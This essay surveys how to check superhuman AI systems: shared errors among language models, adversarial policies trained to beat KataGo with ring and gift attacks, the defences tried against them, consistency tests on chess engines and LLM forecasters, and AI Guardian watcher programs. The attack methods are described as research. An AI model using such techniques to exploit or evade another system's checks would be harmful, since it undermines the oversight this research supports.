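Language models are easier to test for shared errors than Go and chess programs, because multiple-choice exams come with an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

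On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

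Part of this agreement probably comes from the exams. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two. A user who consulted both models would have received nearly the same opinion twice without knowing it.

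Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A Go program that reviews another program's games will likewise miss any mistake that it would have made itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on its benchmark. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Shared errors probably lowered the majority's score, because if 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Weak voters may also have lowered it. At least one of the 15 was right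 on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one.

Researchers can also measure agreement across repeated answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and pairs each answer with each of another model's answers to the same question. Of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. By this measure, the two Go programs in the table would score about 0.5 percent if their errors were independent and 67 percent if their errors were mostly shared.

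Some patterns in the errors have causes other than a shared misconception. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, and it depended mainly on one small model. Ali did not measure how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but it is a good reason to shuffle the options before concluding that two models share a false belief.

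Language models have also made N-version programming easy. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started using them to write many versions of the same program. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than the programs written by 27 students did.

### Which differences make a second opinion worth more

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, A and B:

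P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose programs built by method A fail half the time on 1 percent of inputs, and those built by method B fail half the time on a different 1 percent. Two such programs, one from each method, never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but a small positive one is already a great improvement.

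A difference between two programs makes their agreement stronger evidence only if it changes which positions are hard for them. Superficial differences add little. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would not greatly reduce correlated failures.

Changing the architecture has also helped less than one might expect. Go programs have mostly used convolutional networks, and researchers suspected that this was why so many of them misjudge cyclic groups. They trained a program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. *Vision transformer*, their paper on the experiment, reports that this program lost to the same kind of attack. It also fell behind against the professional Ryan Li in the "flying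 dagger", a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs.

KataGo's developers dealt with that opening by adding hand-constructed positions to its training. The transformer program had not trained on those positions. In this case the training data seems to have mattered more than the type of network, though the evidence is one opening and one lost game.

Programs with different goals can also share faults. KataGo takes the score into account, but Jane Street reported that it failed on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* along with the other programs. The remedy was again new training data.

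A second program is most informative when it uses a different method. Husna and Müller compared KataGo with an exact endgame solver, which uses no learned evaluation. When the two disagree about the result, the solver is right unless it has a bug. But it works only in a narrow class of endgames.

Elsewhere, a weaker player may be a better check than another strong program. Suppose a human errs in 20 percent of hard positions, four times as often as the program, but independently of it. With one sound move and five bad ones, as before, a move they agree on is wrong about 0.26 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the two programs that shared most of their errors. Sharp fights are the most promising place to look for such a human. Morse thought that Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games in Seoul, although KataGo was far better at judging the resulting positions.

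A second opinion can become less valuable over time. Popov and Littlewood warn that testing two programs against each other makes both more reliable but may also make them more alike. If developers fix only the mistakes revealed by disagreements, the mistakes the programs share remain. Human players may also be becoming more like the programs. Professionals now train with KataGo, and its developer thinks this has shaped their intuition, so a professional who approves of move 37 today may be repeating what he learned from a program.

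## Opponents trained to find a program's blind spots

If every strong program misjudges the same kind of position, comparing their moves won't reveal the mistake, but a game lost because of it will. In 2022 Wang and colleagues, from MIT, Berkeley and the research institute FAR AI, trained an *adversary* to look for such mistakes in KataGo. An adversary is a program that learns to beat one particular program, the *victim*, and need not play well against other opponents.

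### Practising against a frozen program

KataGo learns by playing itself, but the adversary learned from games against KataGo with KataGo's weights fixed. The adversary trained only on its own turns, since training on KataGo's turns would also have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The researchers changed the search as well. An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the program's own network to predict both players' moves. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead picked a move at random according to the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network. It could therefore find traps that KataGo falls into, including those an ordinary search would discard because any good player would avoid them. The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they didn't need to see its weights.

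This shortcut treats KataGo as if it played without searching. A more exact version repeats KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The shortcut worked well even when KataGo searched deeply.

The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. It therefore trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the researchers raised that network's search in steps to 131,072 visits a move.

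### The pass trick

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The opponent won by exploiting the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. These games used rules common in computer Go, which omit that step. An empty region counts for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it.

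The adversary took one corner and scattered a few weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. KataGo passed in this way in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and its lead at about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86 points.

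Some readers objected that this was only a dispute about rules, since a human might well pass in the same position and would win under human rules. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that its optional settings for human-style play were switched off. KataGo therefore did make a mistake in the game it was playing, though this is weak evidence of how well it judges Go as people play it. Searching with as few as 32 visits also made KataGo safe from this adversary.

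The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside the territory that Benson's procedure proves safe. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. Both players should leave such an area alone, but the patched KataGo had to move there when nothing else was left to play.

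### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious fault. It involves a *cyclic group*, a chain of stones that loops round and connects to itself. In one typical game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move, and a Go player would have seen the following:

1. White, the adversary, opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90 percent, and a strong human would agree.
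2. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards it is dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edge and lets Black have the centre.
3. Black's stones close around the small white group and form a ring.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and Black mostly plays elsewhere.
5. At move 189, White cuts off the last escape. Black's whole ring is lost, and the game with it.

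Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In many of these games, capturing the small group inside the ring is enough to save it.

KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stays above 99 percent for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A win rate forecasts games between players like the program, so the opponent's strangeness could explain the error until the ring is beyond rescue. After that, the estimate is wrong even for ordinary opponents, because any competent player would win as White.

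The attack also beats KataGo when it searches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is rough, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 84 percent. But KataGo still lost most of the games at that setting, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

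More search helps to some extent. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for opponents that searched more. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

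The adversary plays Go poorly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. When the team put it on a public server for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Human beginners can beat the adversary even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best humans, so its wins over KataGo do not come from being better at Go overall.

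The adversary also took fairly little computing to train, about 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training, by some of the same researchers, lowers the share to 10 percent.

### Why rings cause trouble

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the liberties of a ring-shaped chain more than once. Information in a convolutional network spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so in a simple chain the network can calculate the total at each stone by adding the counts that arrive from the left and the right. In a ring, the same information keeps coming round. If a ring has 20 stones and only two liberties, information about each liberty would reach a stone four times after 40 steps in each direction. The network would then count eight liberties, which is usually enough to keep a chain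 out of danger.

In a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer estimated that this way of counting would work in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so ordinary training would give the network little reason to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70 percent confident that something like this was happening. The team also found positions in which changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring without affecting who is winning, but greatly changes KataGo's evaluation. This supports the idea that the ring itself causes the problem, though not necessarily the idea that KataGo double counts.

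### The same fault in programs built by others

The researchers next tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two programs that other teams had built. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Both programs searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and a beginner would normally have no chance against either. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, while its actual opponent played other moves.

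People can adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS server, a version of KataGo run by someone not involved in the research. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

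This limits what we can learn from a successful reimplementation. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were good evidence that DeepMind's method produces superhuman players, but they also show that it tends to produce this fault. A user who checked KataGo's judgement of a doomed ring against Leela Zero's could easily have got the same wrong answer. Rebuilding a program guards against the original team's coding mistakes, but not against faults that come from the published method.

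The adversary was trained against a different program, so its low win rates against the rebuilt programs don't show that the fault is milder in them. Nobody trained an adversary specifically for Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and Pelrine's games suggest that one would have done much better.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu set a small share of KataGo's training games, at first about 0.08 percent, to start from positions with rings. He had spent hours adding pairs of examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new network, and the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured a ring, but usually in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

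Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They trained a new adversary against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Cost relative to victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
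| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new. For no good reason, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But the superko rule, which bans repeated positions, forbids the recapture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the adversary sets up the position so that this brings one of its dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

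In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. By May the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring adversary for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

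In each of the second defence's nine rounds, the researchers trained the victim until it could handle the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new victim. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It soon coped with every adversary it had met but did not learn a general rule about rings. The final adversary won again, this time with only a very small group of its own inside the victim's ring. Humans find the variations about equally easy to answer.

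This defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66 percent of its games against the hardened one. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

The third defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. If rings fooled KataGo only because its network passes information from neighbour to neighbour, the transformer should have done better. But even the original adversary, which had never met it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, that adversary won 78 percent at 65,536. (The 467 percent in the table is high because the transformer itself had only 563 GPU-days of training. Adapting the existing adversary took about 409.)

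A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, conceded that he seemed to have been wrong when he earlier blamed convolutions. Wu's account of double counting may still describe what happens inside KataGo, but it can't fully explain why Go programs misjudge rings.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with its own habits, so if it doesn't attack rings, it never loses by misjudging them and the error survives. The transformer's failure fits this explanation, because it also learned by self-play, but doesn't prove it. The fault could lie in neural networks more generally, and a much deeper transformer might not have it. A better test would be to train a similar network by another method, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, and then attack that network.

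### Two objections

The adversary needed advantages that no ordinary opponent has. It played about a million games against a program that never changed, and it could consult that program's network at every step. A human who kept losing the same way would soon become suspicious. Someone who could play only a few games against a private program would have been very unlikely to find the ring attack from scratch.

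KataGo is free to download, so anyone can train an opponent against it. Once somebody has found a weakness in a public program, others can use it against a private one, as players did with FineArt. Pelrine didn't need the network or a large number of practice games to exploit the weakness. An inspector checking a program ought to have unlimited access to it, so the need for that access is no objection to using trained opponents for inspection.

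The other objection is that rings hardly ever arise in normal play, and Wu agrees. A quiet move early in a game, like AlphaGo's move 37, probably doesn't depend on one, so the attack gives little direct reason to doubt such a move. Someone studying a game with KataGo can also look for rings and treat its evaluation with caution when there is one.

That only works for a weakness people know about. KataGo had been public since 2019, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this fault before. Rings seldom came up in KataGo's training games, so misjudging them barely affected its results, and ordinary matches rarely exposed the mistake. Nobody knows how many other rare positions KataGo misjudges. The researchers found the gift attack when they restarted training from an early adversary that had not yet settled on rings.

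The objection is stronger against positions that someone places on the board. Before the project began, Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed a strange position that Black can win simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40 percent of the games as Black. One could fairly say that no real game would reach such a position. The ring games, however, started from an empty board, and KataGo chose all its own moves before losing.

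### KataGo's networks in 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has since adopted transformers too. The release notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, and a transformer network followed. AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched its analysis service to this network, and promised fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The company was describing its own product, and its claim concerns ordinary games.

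There appears to be no published test of the new transformers, or of KataGo's other 2026 networks, against the ring or gift attacks. If the new networks learned from the same training games as the older ones, including the added positions, they probably resist the adversaries of 2023 and 2024. It is unknown whether they would withstand an adversary newly trained against them. Tseng's transformer was probably much weaker than KataGo's, but its defeat is a good reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

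### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose someone did train a new adversary against the 2026 networks and it lost every game. Game theorists have a measure that helps to explain how little would follow. The *exploitability* of a program π is the amount by which its most dangerous opponent beats the result that perfect play guarantees:

exploitability(π) = max over all opponents σ of u(σ, π) − v

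Here u(σ, π) is the share of games that σ wins against π, and v is the share that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. In Go without draws, v is 0.5 if the players take each colour equally often. An adversary that wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5.

Any opponent gives such a minimum. Finding the true figure would require trying every possible opponent, including a perfect player. An opponent that loses every game gives no useful information about how the others would do.

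For Go programs the true figure is probably close to 0.5, since a perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time. The difficulty of finding a winning opponent matters more in practice. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider the smallest amount of computing needed to train an adversary that wins at least half its games against the victim. This can't exceed the computing used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal player. Each successful attack lowers this upper limit further. The final adversary won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the program hardened in nine rounds, so beating that program at that setting takes at most 26 percent of the computing used to train it. The true minimum could be far lower, since nobody can try every method of attack.

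A failed attack shows only that one method, with one compute budget, found no weakness. The gift adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network, so its true win rate against that network was probably below about 1.5 percent. But another adversary beat the same network in most of their games.

The nine-round experiment shows even more clearly how a weak adversary can make a program look safe. One adversary that started afresh against the hardened program stopped improving after a total of 1,401 GPU-days, winning only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. A second, with a different starting point and a total of 2,434 GPU-days, also failed when the program searched deeply. If the researchers had tried only these two, they might have concluded that the program was safe at that depth, but another adversary, with a total of 7,337 GPU-days, won 59 percent of games there. The adversaries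 in rounds five, six and eight also did poorly, which made the victims of those rounds look unusually robust until the final adversary beat all three.

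## Consistency checks that need no right answer

Some mistakes take much less computation to find than training an adversary against a Go program, which can take thousands of GPU-days. For example, turning a chess position without pawns upside down doesn't change its true value. A program that scores the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, and a person can know this without knowing who is winning.

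Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich made this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester picks inputs x₁, x₂, … that stand in some relation P, and a relation Q that their true answers must then satisfy. For a program f, the check is:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

In the upside-down example, P is "x₂ is x₁ turned by 180 degrees" and Q is "the two values are equal". The tester must be able to check both relations but doesn't need to know the true answers. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, while a pass shows only that these answers are compatible.

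Software engineers have used such checks, called *metamorphic testing*, since the late 1990s. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same sine for 1.2 and π − 1.2. *Metamorphic Testing*, by Segura, Towey and colleagues, presents the method as a way to test programs that would otherwise be untestable.

### How large the error must be

Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Suppose it gives 0.6 to one board and −0.1 to an equivalent one. The correct score is the same for both boards, so at least one of these scores is off by 0.35 (half the difference between them) or more. The larger error is exactly 0.35 only if the correct score is 0.25, the midpoint. In general, if equivalent boards get scores a and b, at least one score is off by |a − b|/2 or more.

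The error is larger when measured against perfect play, where a position's true value can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the position is a draw, the score of 0.6 is off by 0.6. If it is a win or a loss, one of the scores is off by more than 1. But the scores are forecasts of games between imperfect players, so 0.35 is the fairer figure.

### Four tests for a chess program

Fluri and colleagues used four relations that any amateur can verify:

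1. *Forced move.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the true value. Leela scores each position for the player to move, so 0.6 before the move should become −0.6 after it.
2. *Board symmetry.* Only pawns and castling give the chessboard a direction. Without them, the tester can rotate the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflect it in four ways, and the value stays the same.
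3. *Swapped colours.* The tester gives White's setup to Black and Black's to White, flips the board to match, and lets the other player move. This works for every position.
4. *Recommended move.* The best move keeps the true value, so a program's score should hardly change after the move it recommends. A small change is normal, because a shorter game leaves less uncertainty.

The symmetry test suits Go even better, because stones have no direction and every position has eight equivalent versions. Minigo's data-handling bug produced violations of this symmetry. Swapping the colours also requires giving Black the compensation for moving second.

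### Leela's violations

For three of the tests, the researchers took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The symmetry test needed positions without pawns, which such games rarely produce, so they generated 200,000 at random. Each had eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover. For each board they recorded the largest difference among its versions. Leela searched with 400 visits, enough for superhuman play, at settings that removed almost all randomness.

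| Test | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The 0.09 percent is about 180 boards, and on each of them Leela scored at least one version wrong by more than 0.25. Leela did best with swapped colours, probably because its network always receives the board from the perspective of the player to move. The two positions are then almost the same input, so passing this test is only weak evidence of good judgement.

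In one position from a master game, Leela put Black's winning chance at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0 percent because the move let White force checkmate. Here a person can tell which estimate was wrong by checking White's mating line.

More search reduced the violations, but slowly. When the researchers raised the search from 400 to 3,200 visits, the recommended-move violations fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. Each doubling removed roughly a third to a half of them. The violations fell steadily across the range tested, with no sign that they would stop entirely at some point.

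Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare mistakes, so the researchers tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and measured how much Leela's score changed when each was turned upside down. It kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. In three runs of 50,000 boards, with 1,600 visits per search, the score changed by more than 0.5 on between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of the boards, compared with 0.05 percent in a random sample of the same size. The algorithm needed only Leela's scores, and all the experiments on Leela together took just 73.5 GPU-days.

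### Stockfish and the order of moves

Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four tests. The researchers let it examine 81,000 positions per search, which made it about as strong as Leela with 400 visits. Its scores differed by more than 0.5 for 1.8 percent of the symmetric boards and for about 1 percent of the positions in each of the other tests. These figures aren't comparable with Leela's because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, which enlarges the differences.

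Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, which that version still offered, produced fewer violations than the neural network. But it examined 4.1 million positions per search to reach the same playing strength. When limited to 81,000, it violated the symmetry test on 6.9 percent of boards and did about as badly as the network, or worse, on the other tests. The deeper search probably made it more consistent.

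Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported similar trouble in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023). They tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations for every relation they tried. One relation compares positions of unequal value. If a tester replaces a player's rook with a queen, that player's score shouldn't fall. Stockfish rarely broke this rule.

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, but they objected that Stockfish had looked only ten turns ahead and that many of the positions were random or came from puzzles. At that depth, swapping the colours produced a large discrepancy, of more than a pawn, in about 10 percent of the original positions but only about 1 percent of positions from real games.

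Large discrepancies can still occur in real games at greater depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, a search 20 turns deep gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave the same side an advantage of 2.17 pawns. From a depth of 25 onwards, the two scores agreed reasonably well. The researchers also let Stockfish search 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the violations stopped beyond some depth.

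The researchers traced many of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Rotating or mirroring the board changes that order. The shortcuts that Stockfish adds to alpha-beta search depend on the order, so changing it can make Stockfish search different lines. When they forced the same order on both boards, 95 percent of the discrepancies in random positions at depth 10 vanished. At depth 20 only 10 percent vanished, although about half shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

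Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature of chess programs, not a bug. A patch could make the order independent of the board's orientation, but it would slow Stockfish down without making it play better, so, as they argue, its programmers have little reason to add one. The violations still matter to someone who relies on a single score. One of the masters they interviewed said that the analysis on chess.com runs at a depth of 18, and at such depths the user may get either of two incompatible scores. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how far to trust either.

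### What a program can pass and still get wrong

A program that scores every position 0 passes all four tests and is useless. Consistency is therefore only a necessary condition for being right, and a rotation test can't detect a mistake that the program makes in every orientation. A doomed ring of Go stones is still doomed after the board is turned, so KataGo would probably misjudge it in all eight rotated and mirrored versions, and the agreement among its scores might look reassuring.

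A violation also doesn't show which answer is wrong. With the rook move to e8, the mistake was easy to identify because it led to checkmate. When two scores for a quiet position conflict, the tester needs a longer search, a tablebase or some other evidence to decide between them, and both may be wrong.

A programmer can easily make a program pass the symmetry test by having it score all the symmetric versions of a board and report the average, which is the same whichever version it starts from. In the earlier example, it would report 0.25 for both boards instead of 0.6 and −0.1. If the position is lost, the correct score is −1, so 0.25 is off by 1.25. Averaging helps when the errors on different versions partly cancel, and KataGo's random rotations have some of this effect over a long search. But averaging leaves any error that all versions share, and it removes the disagreement that would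 have warned the user.

Anyone could apply the symmetry test to AlphaGo's move 37 by giving KataGo all eight rotations and reflections of the board with its random rotation switched off. Widely different win rates would be a good reason to distrust KataGo's evaluation of the move. Similar win rates would rule out errors that depend on the board's orientation, which are only a small part of the errors it could make.

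### Language models as chess judges

Language models do far worse on these tests than chess programs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score chess positions in hundredths of a pawn. One test rotated 500 positions without pawns upside down and kept only the pairs of original and rotated positions that Stockfish scored almost equally. Even the best model gave scores within three pawns of each other for only 10.6 percent of the pairs. The models often wrongly rejected the rotated positions as illegal.

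Those refusals can distort the results. For one model, only 32 of the 500 pairs had two ordinary scores, and an average difference over those 32 would leave out nearly all of its failures. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs. On the four other transformations, the more consistent models generally also gave scores closer to Stockfish's.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

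Consistency checks are also useful for language models that estimate the probability of future events, because the right answers don't exist yet. In 2023 experiments, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add up to 1, but in 10.9 percent of the pairs the sum was off by more than 0.2. Some of GPT-4's forecasts also showed sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible.

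The researchers then told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. This reduced the share of large violations to 2.9 percent but did not make the forecasts more consistent in general. On a different test, which reworded the same question, the share rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, and will buy or sell tickets at 60 cents that pay $1 if the named party wins. A trader can sell the forecaster one ticket on each party for $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1.

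Their actual measure uses a market in which a trader who changes a probability earns the change in its logarithm if the event happens. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite. The trader moves them to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same whatever happens. That guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If the forecasts add up to 1, V is zero. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, V is about 0.01, and the trader moves the probabilities to roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.1 away from 1, but V is almost six times as large because errors near 0 and 1 lose more money in this market.

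The researchers counted a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the opposite-event check on more than half of the pairs. Among the forecasters tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. The best indicator of accuracy was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, to equal the chance of both. Violations of this check had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the opposite-event check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The sample of forecasters was small, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so a consistent forecaster isn't necessarily accurate.

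An experiment by the same team supports that caution. They built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and reports the probabilities the trader would have moved to. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and they did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes the opposite-event check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to satisfy by accident.

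Later papers differ on how serious the problem is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly, and calls this ability largely mature. Newer models or easier checks could explain the difference from the earlier results. How the tester asks may also matter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for related probabilities first in separate conversations and then in a single one. The single conversation is a weaker test because the model can fit each answer to its earlier ones.

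*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still treats inconsistency as a serious weakness, and reports a method that improves both consistency and accuracy. The method generates related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent, and collects the forecaster's probability and written reasoning for each. It then uses the reasoning to reconcile the forecasts. This may work better than adjusting the numbers alone because the reasoning can reveal which forecast rests on a mistake, such as a misread question.

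## Watcher programs

A second program could run tests like these while the first one plays, and raise an alarm or step in when something looks wrong. With such a *watcher program*, people wouldn't have to follow reasoning they can't understand.

### AI Guardians

In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed "AI Guardians". *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) divides AI programs into operational ones, such as the program that drives a car, and oversight ones that keep the operational ones within the law. The Etzionis compare this with the supervisors, auditors and inspectors in human organisations. *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems*, a 2023 note from Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their name for the arrangement, "a tiered decision-making system".

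The Etzionis give three reasons why people can't oversee the programs unaided. The programs make many decisions on their own, nobody can trace the steps behind a decision, and the programs go on learning after their release, so an earlier test may no longer apply. (The last reason doesn't affect a Go program whose weights stay fixed.) They also predict that guardians would have advantages over human inspectors, because guardians wouldn't tire, would need a tiny fraction of the time, and would be less likely to misuse private information, having no interests of their own. The article describes no working guardian.

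The jobs proposed for guardian programs differ greatly in difficulty. A monitor in a self-driving car would only have to compare the car's speed with the speed limit. An interrogator would have to determine whether a bank's program refused a loan because of the applicant's race, and whether its programmers intended that. This requires explaining an opaque program's decision, which is the problem guardians were supposed to solve.

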